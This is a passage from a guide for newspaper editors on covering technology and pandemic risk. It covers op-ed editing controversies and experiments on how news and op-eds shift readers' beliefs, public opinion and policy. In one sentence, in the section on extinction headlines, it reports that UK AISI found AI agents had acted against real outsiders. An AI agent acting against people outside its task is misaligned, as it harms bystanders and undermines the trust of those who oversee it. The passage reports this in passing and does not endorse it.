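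TIME was right to publish Yudkowsky's op-ed. He followed his belief to its consequences, which most people who share it don't do, and readers could judge both the belief and the consequences. The weakness was that he gave so little evidence for his near-certainty. He was also vague about how the ban would work, and an editor could have asked whether a fuller plan existed. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI applications.

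### Chan in The New York Times

Alina Chan is a molecular biologist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts and co-author of a book on the origin of Covid-19. The Times published Chan (2024), *Why the Pandemic Probably Started in a Lab, in 5 Key Points*, on 3 June. Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases until 2022, testified before Congress the same day.

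Two of her five points are facts. The pandemic began in the city with the leading laboratory for SARS-like viruses, and that laboratory and American partners had proposed making viruses with the defining feature of the one that causes Covid. The funder rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead. Her claim that the laboratory's precautions could not have contained such a virus is an inference. The other two points concern gaps in the evidence for a market origin, which favour a laboratory origin only to the extent that the missing evidence should have turned up by now.

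The most useful criticism came from Hosang (2024), in *NYT unleashes the Lab Leak theory on the public debate once again*, written for the media watchdog FAIR. Chan called it alarming that scientists at the laboratory had fallen ill with "Covid-like symptoms" in autumn 2019, and linked to a Wall Street Journal article. By then the US intelligence report on those illnesses had been public for almost a year. It described symptoms consistent with colds or allergies, along with some not typical of Covid, and said several of the researchers had confirmed cases of other illnesses. The agencies concluded that the episode supported neither explanation of the pandemic's origin. The Times tells authors that it prefers primary sources to news stories, and relying on the intelligence report would have changed Chan's sentence.

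Hosang also objected to what Chan left out. Chan mentioned that Shi Zhengli, who led the coronavirus work, had at first wondered whether the virus came from her own laboratory, but not that Shi said she had then searched its records and found no match. Readers should have had Shi's answer, even though she may not have told the truth. Editors can't find such gaps from an annotated draft, because it lists sources only for what the author included. Kingsbury told CJR in 2026 that guest writers must let the people they criticise respond, though the response doesn't always appear in the text. It should appear when an essay suggests that a named scientist may have caused a pandemic.

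An epidemiologist and a microbiologist argued in *The New York Times Is Failing Its Readers Badly on Covid* (Gonsalves and Moore, 2024) that the newspaper should not have run the essay. They pointed out that Chan had never worked on infectious diseases, and compared her case to claims that HIV does not cause AIDS. The comparison fails because they accepted that the origin of Covid was unknown, and in the survey of 168 scientists published earlier that year, about one in five put the probability of a natural origin at 50 per cent or less. That is enough support to justify an op-ed, but with "probably" in the headline, the newspaper needed to include a sentence telling readers that most specialists thought otherwise.

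The same critics complained in Science-Based Medicine's *Why is the New York Times now promoting an anti-science agenda* that the Times had told colleagues it would not consider rebuttals. This matches the newspaper's published policy, which discourages essays that respond to other opinion pieces and directs replies to the Letters page, where a letter is too short to answer five illustrated points. CJR reported that a virologist answered all five on X within hours, but most readers of the essay would never have seen the answers.

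A reply to an op-ed can sway readers. The biologist who writes the blog Why Evolution Is True told readers that Chan's essay had strengthened his belief in a laboratory leak. He changed his mind when the vaccine scientist Paul Offit published a rebuttal, and described his reversal in the post *The lab leak theory for the origin of the Covid virus* (2024). He was embarrassed to find that he had posted Offit's arguments a few months earlier and forgotten them.

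The Nation, which had run the attack on Chan, handled replies better than the Times. It printed a letter from two biologists who said Chan had cited more recent studies than her critics had, and then the critics' answer, in Gonsalves and Moore's *Writing About Science*. When an op-ed takes a minority position on a risk, or accuses someone by name, the desk should offer the other side a piece of similar length and link the two. The desk should also check the reply. The CJR article that mentioned the virologist's response also said a "slim majority" of the surveyed scientists favoured a natural origin, when four in five did.

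### Who writes the headline

Authors rarely write their own headlines. The Washington Examiner warns contributors that its editor has the final say and will usually rewrite the headline, partly to reach more readers. Callan might submit "Flu experiments need stricter rules" and find her name under "The next pandemic will start in a lab". Most readers will see only the headline, so editors should fact-check it as carefully as the essay and show it to the author before publication. Under IPSO's code, a headline that the text does not support counts as an inaccuracy.

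A headline can misstate the dispute behind an op-ed. In April 2021 The Guardian published an op-ed on geoengineering by the climate scientists Ray Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann, headlined "Some say we can 'solar-engineer' ourselves out of the climate crisis. Don't buy it". A fact-checker would ask who had made that claim. A US National Academies report published the month before had recommended research alongside emissions cuts, not in place of them.

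The argument under the headline, that people would have to keep replacing the particles or face sudden warming, was stronger. But how long they would have to continue depends on how quickly they also cut emissions or remove carbon dioxide. That October, The New York Times published "What's the Least Bad Way to Cool the Planet?" by David Keith, who treated reflecting sunlight as a temporary measure for a world that had already stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air. Much of the disagreement between the two essays comes from imagining different deployments. An editor can ask anyone writing on this subject to say in one sentence how much cooling they mean, for how long, and alongside what emissions cuts.

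### The Cotton essay

One instructive failure of op-ed editing comes from outside technology. On 3 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the New York Times published an essay by Senator Tom Cotton that called for the military to put down riots. Adam Rubenstein, an editor who worked on the essay, later wrote in The Atlantic that Cotton's office had first offered a piece about Twitter's threat to lock the senator's account, in a passage quoted by Indignity's *What did Tom Cotton really say about the troops?*. The op-ed editor suggested that Cotton write instead about whether the president should invoke the Insurrection Act, which allows troops on American streets. Cotton's staff filed a draft early the next morning, and the essay ran that day. Rubenstein says he corrected errors and exchanged several drafts with Cotton's office, according to The New American's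 *Former Timesman*. James Bennet, who ran the section, admitted that he had not read the essay before publication.

Bennet at first defended the decision, arguing in a statement quoted in Salon's *After Tom Cotton's "Send in the Troops" op-ed* (2020) that readers who oppose a powerful senator's view need to know it fully. Sewell Chan, a former op-ed editor at the paper, replied that the piece was neither original nor timely (Nieman Lab, 2020). More than a thousand Times employees signed a protest letter. In a statement printed by Talking Points Memo, the paper then blamed a "rushed editorial process" and promised more fact-checking and fewer op-eds. Bennet resigned a few days later.

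In a column excerpted in the John Locke Foundation's *National Review editor probes NYT op-ed controversy* (2020), the conservative editor Rich Lowry objected that the Times had not identified a single factual error in Tom Cotton's essay. The editors' note later added to the essay, which appears in Mediaite's *NY Times Adds Editors' Note to Tom Cotton Op-Ed After Internal Uproar*, partly addressed his objection. The editors wrote that Cotton had presented unproven allegations about left-wing radicals as fact, overstated how much of the violence fell on the police, and put a paraphrase of the Constitution in quotation marks. They also called the headline incendiary and admitted that the Times had written it.

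An editor with an extra day could have fixed all these faults. Yet the paper concluded in its note that the essay "should not have been published". Lowry's complaint still has some merit, because the paper used its own editing mistakes as grounds for disowning the whole piece, and readers could not easily tell whether it had done so over the facts or the opinion. When Kingsbury took over, she hired more fact-checkers and added layers of review, which at least addressed the problem described in the note. The columnist Paul Krugman publicly criticised the changes and left.

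An editor who finds a fault in a published risk op-ed can choose a remedy that fits it. A false statement needs a correction that gives the old wording and the new. An undisclosed tie or a misleading headline needs a dated editors' note at the top. If Callan's count of laboratories turns out to be wrong, the editor should also explain in the correction how the error affects the forecast she based on it. If ten years pass without a laboratory-made pandemic, there is nothing to correct, but the desk could ask her to write about her current estimate.

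## What the coverage does to readers' beliefs

If a newspaper runs Dr Callan's op-ed, some readers will probably finish it more worried about flu experiments. Researchers measure such changes with experiments that randomly assign some people to read an article and others not to. Most of these experiments used articles on taxes, crime or the climate, so an editor who covers AI or virus research has to judge how far the results apply to those subjects.

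### Five op-eds and two audiences

Coppock and colleagues recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Most read one of five published op-eds, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on all five subjects. The op-eds argued that passengers should pay for the Amtrak railway, that everyone should pay the same rate of income tax, that veterans should get vouchers for private health care, that Wall Street does more good than people think, and that politicians bully scientists who doubt climate alarm. Participants answered the questions again 10 and 30 days later, without rereading the op-ed.

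The team also emailed 32,498 journalists, congressional staff, academics, financiers and other professionals, and 2,181 of them completed a version without the climate op-ed. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* corrects slightly wrong figures in the published article for both samples and for the average effects, and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

On average, an op-ed moved the Mechanical Turk readers 0.52 standard deviations towards the author's position and the professionals 0.28. Opinions on the other subjects barely changed, which suggests that people were responding to the arguments they had read. All five op-eds argued for libertarian positions. On Mechanical Turk, both Republicans and Democrats moved towards the author's position, Republicans by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.58.

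Of the five op-eds, the one on climate is the closest to a dispute about technology risk, and it had the smallest effect on the Mechanical Turk readers, at 0.28. People may hold firmer opinions on the climate than on Amtrak. The professionals never saw the climate op-ed, so the study can't show whether an op-ed on a scientific dispute would sway them. Only about one in 15 of the professionals invited took part, and those who did may be unusually willing to listen to an argument.

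About half of each effect had faded after ten days. Among the Mechanical Turk readers, the rest was still there after 30 days. Coppock and colleagues had expected a steady decline. They suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind for a while and also supplies information that people keep. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately.

The Cato Institute, where two of the three researchers worked, paid the Mechanical Turk participants a dollar for each survey. The professionals took part unpaid. Cato's scholars had written four of the five op-eds, so the institute had a reason to welcome evidence that op-eds work. Cato agreed in advance that the team could publish any result, and the data are public, so other researchers can check the figures. A reporter who cites the study should still mention Cato's involvement.

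### From standard deviations to readers

An editor can make more sense of 0.52 standard deviations by converting it into people. Suppose that readers' opinions follow a bell curve, that half of them agree with the author beforehand, and that the op-ed shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. The extra number who agree afterwards, out of every 1,000 who read it, is:

1,000 × (Φ(*d*) − 0.5)

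Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, and Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *d*. When *d* is 0.52, that share is 0.698, which gives 198 readers.

| What people read, and when they answered | Effect | Extra readers per 1,000 who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average op-ed, Mechanical Turk, at once | 0.52 | About 200 |
| Average op-ed, Mechanical Turk, after 10 to 30 days | About 0.26 | About 100 |
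| Climate op-ed, Mechanical Turk, at once | 0.28 | About 110 |
| Average op-ed, professionals, at once | 0.28 | About 110 |

Coppock and colleagues also split the scale at the control group's midpoint and found a net change of 20 percentage points among the Mechanical Turk readers. Many of them may have moved only slightly, from just below the midpoint to just above it, so the figure doesn't mean that one reader in five reversed their opinion. The change also depends on how many readers agreed at the start. If only one in ten agreed with the author beforehand, as might happen with a call for a drastic ban, the same shift would add about 12 percentage points.

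Most people who buy a newspaper won't read a given op-ed. According to internal surveys that Coppock and colleagues obtained, 95 per cent of New York Times readers look at the opinion section. The researchers guessed that a quarter of those read a given piece. On these assumptions, about 238 of every 1,000 Times readers would read an op-ed, and a month later about 24 more of them would agree with its author than if the paper had not run it.

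Coppock and colleagues estimated that even a widely read op-ed reaches about 0.2 per cent of American adults. If a tenth of those readers changed their minds, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points, which is too small a change for an ordinary poll to detect.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction distract from present harms, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt and other critics have complained. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split evenly between Americans and Britons.

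Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction. Depending on the group, all five were about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

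The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, and some would have come true by luck, so they corrected for the number of tests. Results marked "clear" survived the correction.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28, clear | – | +0.25, clear |
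| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18, clear | – | +0.12, not clear |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not clear |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. Only the drop of 0.42 fits the critics' complaint, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. These results are fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people indifferent to bias or job losses.

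The study is weaker evidence about attention. Participants could rate every danger highly, but readers have limited time and editors have limited front-page space. Participants also answered right after seeing the headlines, so the study can't show whether the extra worry lasted a week or changed what they read next. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

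Hoes and Gilardi also found that people in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. The University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quoted Gilardi as saying that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. This slightly overstates the finding, because participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, and someone can think a disaster unlikely and still worry about it a great deal. The experiments also took place two years before UK AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real outsiders, so readers might respond differently to the same headlines today.

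### Coverage that fades, and coverage that answers back

Readers of a news story go on to see other stories, some of which contradict it. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, recreated this in an experiment on climate change that surveyed the same Americans four times, with 2,898 people staying to the end. According to MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022), participants first read an accurate science article. In the second and third surveys, they could get another science article, an opinion piece sceptical of climate science, or a report on the parties' arguments about the issue.

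The science articles made people's beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, including among Republicans and people who had rejected the idea that humans are warming the planet. Both effects then faded. Sceptical opinion pieces weakened them further, while reports on the partisan argument did not. According to GW Today's *Study*, a George Washington University announcement, Republicans who read the sceptical pieces were more likely than Democrats to doubt the scientific consensus afterwards.

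A newsroom can therefore report that politicians disagree about a risk without necessarily undoing the effect of its science coverage on readers' beliefs, but an op-ed that attacks the science may undo some of that effect. This is a reason to check such op-eds carefully, but not to reject them all, because the sceptic may be right about a disputed risk.

The op-ed effects that Coppock and colleagues measured held steady from day 10 to day 30, which seems to conflict with the fading that Nyhan and colleagues found. The difference may be due to the subject, since most Americans had heard about climate change many times before the experiment, whereas readers probably learned something new from an op-ed on Amtrak's finances. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, a reader's first article about gain-of-function research might have a longer-lasting effect than their hundredth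 about the climate.

Other climate experiments also found that an opposing message can cancel the effect of an accurate one. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 participants. A statement of the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by about 20 percentage points, but the gain disappeared when a message disputing the consensus followed. People who saw only the disputing message lowered their estimates by 9 points.

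Repeating a claim can make it more believable, even to people who disagree with it. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues ran two experiments with people who accepted climate science (*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, 2024). Claims seemed truer to participants the second time they saw them, and the increase was about as large for sceptical claims as for scientific ones. Participants still believed the scientific claims more. A newsroom that repeats "AI will kill us all" or "the danger is pure hype" in every background paragraph may make that claim seem truer, even if each story attributes it properly.

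Real newspaper articles can change sceptics' views a little. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers gave 935 climate sceptics either one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or an article on something else. Belief that the problem was urgent rose by 0.23 standard deviations, or about 90 readers per 1,000 by the conversion above. An index that also covered support for policies, personal action and donations to a campaign group rose by only 0.07, or about 30 per 1,000, and the change in beliefs accounted for most of that. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* similarly found that telling people what scientists thought changed their beliefs in the short run, but not their support for action or willingness to give money.

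### Who is speaking, and how sure they are

Editors put a lot of effort into finding credible experts and describing them accurately, but it is hard to measure how much the speaker's identity affects readers, because people already have opinions about real experts and newspapers. *When do sources persuade* avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet, presenting it as much more credible to some participants than to others, and then having them read op-eds attributed to it. The difference in trust was still measurable up to ten days later. Higher trust made arguments on partisan topics somewhat more persuasive but did not help those on a less politicised issue, and the paper describes its findings as mixed.

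In Imundo and Rapp's experiments on false balance, too, a contrarian's statements lowered perceived consensus whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Accurate job titles are still worth printing because readers need them to weigh a source. But an editor who runs a weak claim shouldn't expect the words "who has no training in virology" to do much to reduce its effect on readers.

Evidence on reporting uncertainty is more encouraging. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments and found that articles showing experts in conflict tended to lower trust or belief, whereas articles giving a range or a margin of error had no effect or a slightly positive one. The same year, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when a number came with a range, but their trust in the number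 and its source fell only slightly. Vague verbal warnings lowered trust more than numerical ranges did.

These studies mostly used measured quantities, such as unemployment. The rival estimates for flu laboratories rest largely on assumptions and are much further apart, so readers may react differently to them. Still, the results support explaining to readers why two estimates differ, rather than quoting two scientists who call each other wrong.

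### Sunlight, volcanoes and viruses

Opponents of geoengineering research fear that people who hear about a technical fix will lose interest in cutting emissions. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this directly in 2015. They gave 3,000 people in the United States and England information about climate change, and some of them first read about geoengineering. Those readers became slightly more concerned about the climate than the control group, and people with opposing cultural values disagreed less about whether the science was sound.

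Christine Merk and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinion in 2016. They recruited more than 650 Germans, told some of them about reflecting sunlight with particles, and then offered everyone a chance to pay for reductions in carbon emissions. Those told about the particles paid for more reductions, apparently because the idea alarmed them. Both experiments are evidence against the fear that a news story will make ordinary readers complacent. They can't show what a government or an oil company would do with the same information, and few participants would have known much about the technology at the time.

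Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon found in 2015 that British participants supported geoengineering more when the description likened it to natural processes. Reporters often introduce the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere by comparing it to the eruption of Mount Pinatubo. The comparison is accurate and easy to picture, but it may also make the idea sound more natural, so it is worth adding a sentence on how a deployment would differ from an eruption.

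For gain-of-function research, the nearest evidence comes from Covid-19. In 2020 Toby Bolsen and colleagues showed Americans messages that presented the virus as natural or as engineered in a laboratory, and the messages changed what people believed about its origin. The study did not test how readers respond to a story about flu in ferrets, or to two scientists whose estimates differ by a factor of millions. Editors covering gain-of-function research therefore have to rely on research on climate change and AI, which may not apply to their subject.

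### Reading in a survey and reading at breakfast

People in a survey have agreed to read the article and usually have nothing else on the screen, whereas ordinary readers may skip it if the headline suggests it will annoy them. Experiments in ordinary conditions have therefore found much smaller effects on readers' beliefs.

In 2005 Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly assigned households in Virginia to receive a subscription to the left-leaning *Washington Post*, the right-leaning *Washington Times*, or neither. The groups differed little in political knowledge, opinions on events or turnout. But both newspapers, even the *Times*, raised support for the Democratic candidate for governor. In 2013 Jennifer Jerit and colleagues compared a laboratory experiment with a field experiment on newspaper stories. Some attitudes moved a lot in the laboratory, but only one of 17 measures changed significantly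 in the field.

Newspapers may still influence their readers despite these weak results. Many people in the field experiments may never have opened the paper, and if one household in five reads a story, the average effect across all households is a fifth of the effect on readers. Coppock and colleagues thought both studies were probably too small to detect an effect of that size. Because many people may never read a given op-ed, they described their own estimates as a likely upper limit on the effect of op-eds in ordinary life.

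*Influence of unknown media on public opinion* separated the choice to read from the effect of reading. Given the choice, people avoided news outlets they had never heard of, but reading one influenced them about as much as reading a well-known outlet. Readers are protected from an obscure website mainly by not visiting it, and that protection disappears when a friend shares the link or a larger newspaper repeats the story.

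*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) tested readers in conditions closer to ordinary browsing. The researchers worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, which invited visitors to join an unspecified experiment and then browse as usual. The visitors actually saw a copy of the site, where the top story was sometimes true and sometimes false. The researchers corrected the false stories afterwards. The experiment covered four topics and included about 15,200 people.

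In the crime experiment, participants saw a story of a few sentences on a home page. Of those who saw the true version, 68.5 per cent knew that crime in Germany had fallen, compared with 35.2 per cent of those who saw the false one, a difference of 33.3 points. The difference was 23.7 points when the same text appeared as an advertisement from an invented outlet called TruthExpress.de. But none of the stories had a detectable effect on attitudes or policy preferences, and people who read that crime was rising felt no less safe walking alone after dark.

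Op-eds changed policy attitudes and these news items didn't, probably because an op-ed argues for a policy while a short news item only reports a number. Some of the German questions were also only loosely related to the story. Learning that crime has fallen, for example, gives readers little reason to change their minds about facial recognition cameras. This suggests that readers of a risk story will readily accept a figure, even a wrong one, but that few will change their view on a ban because of it.

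### Thirty-five experiments on the whole country

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, experimented with real news coverage instead of a survey. Over nearly five years, they persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part. For each experiment, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as climate or immigration, and two to five outlets agreed on a subject within it and wrote their own articles. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly picked one of the two for the articles to run. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted posts on Twitter.

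Posts about the policy area rose by 19.4 per cent on the first day, and the effect was gone by about the sixth. Over the week, the articles generated an average of 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7 per cent of one ordinary day's volume, or 10.4 per cent of the week's. More people took part, so the increase did not come only from the same enthusiasts posting more. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

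The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles. The articles may have persuaded people, or they may have prompted people who already agreed to speak up, but the study can't show which.

A few small outlets can evidently get thousands of people talking about a subject within days, though a single article seldom changes national opinion. Larger outlets may have a much greater effect. King and colleagues found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 per cent for a day after an unexpected New York Times story about fracking and drinking water. They did not randomise that story, so something else may have contributed to the rise. None of the 11 areas they studied was a speculative technology, and both Twitter and the news business have changed a great deal since 2016.

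### American opinion in autumn 2026

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

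In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but respondents were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others. This does not necessarily contradict the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which people thought catastrophe less likely than present harms, because Quinnipiac asked about concern rather than likelihood.

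A poll's results depend heavily on its wording, so Roser (2026) compared five polls in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Many people chose a middle answer when a survey offered one, including 37 per cent in a Pew Research Center survey. Every survey still found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent more excited than concerned.

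Media coverage is unlikely to explain all of the recent rise in concern about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked its question every year since 2021, and the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. The extinction statement and Yudkowsky's essay in TIME both appeared in 2023, but millions of people also used ChatGPT for the first time between the two surveys. Some will have worried because of what they read, and others because they had seen a machine do their homework or work similar to their job.

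Coverage explains the trend since then even less well. Pew's figure stayed between 50 and 52 per cent through 2026, but Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened. As Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported, nearly four in ten adults now said AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Both pollsters surveyed a public that read the same news, so anyone who attributes one trend to the coverage also has to explain why the other differs.

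Events influence both public opinion and news coverage. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, noted that the heads of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, and that data centres had become an issue in major election races. A voter may dislike a nearby data centre without ever having read about extinction. Young adults turned against AI more sharply than others in the Gallup survey, and poor job prospects could explain that as well as news coverage could.

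Readers' beliefs can also influence coverage. News organisations compete for readers, so an editor who sees that worried readers click on worrying stories will commission more of them. Coverage and concern would then rise together even if the stories changed nobody's mind.

If one widely read op-ed shifts national opinion by 0.02 percentage points, it would take 700 to produce the 14-point rise in Pew's survey, assuming that all of them pushed the same way, their effects didn't fade and no replies countered them. Television, social media and front-page news reach far more people than op-eds do, so coverage could still have contributed a good part of the rise. To measure that part, researchers would need a comparison group that had lived through the same events without seeing the same stories. King and colleagues created one by choosing the publication week at random, but researchers have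 no such group for the 2023 extinction statement.

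## What the coverage does to policymakers

Coverage can affect policy in four ways. It can persuade a policymaker directly, so an op-ed that moves national opinion by 0.02 percentage points could still change a law if one of the readers it persuades chairs the relevant committee. It can push a subject up the agenda, so that politicians feel they must respond whatever they think of it. It can make an expert well known enough for a committee to call as a witness. It can also change voters' minds, and politicians may follow the voters.

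### Persuading a politician with evidence

The best experiment on the first route used research findings rather than news stories. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies and changed their beliefs after seeing the results. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples.

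In a second experiment, the researchers invited some mayors at a national convention to a session on research about a simple policy, which was to send taxpayers a reminder letter. Learning about the research made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33 per cent increase among those who attended, measured 15 to 24 months later. About 30 per cent of these municipalities would therefore have sent the letters anyway, and about 40 per cent did so after the session.

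Reminder letters are cheap, a mayor can order them without anyone else's approval, and nobody campaigns against them. A ban on flu experiments faces determined opponents with their own evidence, so a newspaper article would probably have a much smaller effect on whether a legislature passed one. The professionals in the op-ed experiment by Coppock and colleagues included congressional staff, but the researchers measured their opinions, not what they did at work.

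No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how legislators respond to news about AI risk. In the closest study, published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators. Emails that told a story and emails that gave expert information attracted about equal interest, and both attracted more than a plain email. Clicking on a link does not mean a legislator will vote for a bill, but the result suggests that a vivid case can get a legislator's attention as easily as a careful assessment can.

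*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares survey answers from 2022 and 2023. Support for regulation among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two surveys. As with Pew's polls of the public, the comparison can't separate the effect of the news from that of ChatGPT itself.

### Getting onto the agenda

The clearest evidence that news coverage can change government decisions comes from disaster relief. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined the US response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Disasters that happened during the Olympics, or when other big stories filled the television news, got less coverage and were less likely to receive American relief. The Olympics have nothing to do with how badly people need help, so Eisensee and Strömberg concluded that coverage influenced the decisions. However, sending relief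 is quick and has few opponents, unlike regulating an industry.

Research on parliaments is more mixed. *Minimal or Massive* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2011) describes 19 studies of whether the media influence political agendas. Eight found considerable influence, four found some, and seven found little or none. The studies measured agendas in different ways, from parliamentary debates to public spending, which may explain some of the disagreement.

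In *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?*, Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues (2016) used comparable data from seven European countries to track media coverage and parliamentary questions over time. The media had more influence where a single party governed, entirely because opposition parties reacted more strongly there. An opposition member can use a bad headline to embarrass a minister, and asking a question takes almost no effort. The results are therefore better evidence of which subjects politicians raise than of which laws they pass.

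Coverage and policy can also have a common cause. For a study published in 1983, Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues interviewed members of the public and policymakers before and after an American television investigation into fraud in home health care. Both groups came to see the problem as more important. The dates alone would suggest that the broadcast led to the policy response, but the response came mainly from the journalists' work with Senate staff before the programme aired rather than from public pressure afterwards.

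### Witnesses and voters

Nobody seems to have measured how much press coverage improves an expert's chance of testifying. Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and testified to a Senate subcommittee that July, but he had also shared the Turing Award, which may explain the invitation. Committee staff may find witnesses through the news, a lobbyist or a colleague. Researchers could compare past witness lists with news archives to see whether experts with similar publication records were more likely to testify after a burst of coverage. They would also need to ask committee staff how they found each witness, because an expert may be in the news for the same reason a committee wants to hear from them.

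There is better evidence that voters' opinions influence policymakers. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave randomly chosen state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Politicians evidently respond to public opinion when they know what it is, but they often misjudge it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that American state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. A legislator without a local poll may rely on the news to judge what voters want, so coverage could affect how legislators vote even if it changed few voters' minds.

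### Bird flu, 2011 to 2014

The dispute over Ron Fouchier's and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's ferret experiments began almost three years before the US government paused funding.

| Date | Coverage and expert statements | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Fouchier describes his results at a conference in Malta; *New Scientist* reports them | |
| December 2011 | Newspapers around the world pick up the story | A federal advisory board asks journals to leave out details |
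| January 2012 | A *New York Times* editorial is headlined "An Engineered Doomsday"; 39 flu researchers agree to pause the work | |
| March 2012 | | The board drops its objection to publication; the government issues rules for risky research |
| June–July 2014 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discloses accidents with anthrax and bird flu; the Cambridge Working Group calls for a halt | |
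| October 2014 | | The White House pauses funding for some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS |

Coverage does little to explain the first official action, because the advisory board was reviewing the papers in the autumn of 2011, before most newspapers had mentioned them. It also does little to explain the timing of the pause, because the heaviest coverage in the winter of 2011–12 led to new rules but left the funding in place.

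The accidents in government laboratories fit the timing of the pause much better, and the White House cited recent biosafety incidents when it announced the pause. But none of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. If officials had worried only about careless handling, they could have retrained staff and inspected freezers. Three years of argument in journals and newspapers may explain why they also stopped funding experiments that had not caused an accident. The published version of Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby's risk estimate can't have prompted the decision, because it didn't appear until that December.

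New experiments may also have prompted the pause. In June 2014 Kawaoka's team reported building a virus that resembled the 1918 pandemic flu. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need the White House science office's drafts and emails from that year. A draft of the pause written before June would weaken the case that the accidents caused it. If the first draft came in July and quoted the Cambridge Working Group, the scientists' campaign would look more important.

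The change of president explains the timing of the 2025 executive order better than any change in coverage does. Donald Trump had promoted the laboratory-leak theory since 2020 and returned to office in January 2025. His administration published a web page on the theory, *Lab Leak* (The White House, 2025), that April, and the order followed in May. The coverage may still have helped by making the theory respectable enough for officials to cite.

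The order's effects did not closely match the headlines either. Public argument had been about flu and coronaviruses. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy that grew out of the order, about half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 involved tuberculosis. The new policy covers all pathogens and bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including reviving extinct viruses. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules, said it could prove too lax or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also reported that some supporters of regulation feared the vague wording would make the rules more confusing.

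### State bans on geoengineering

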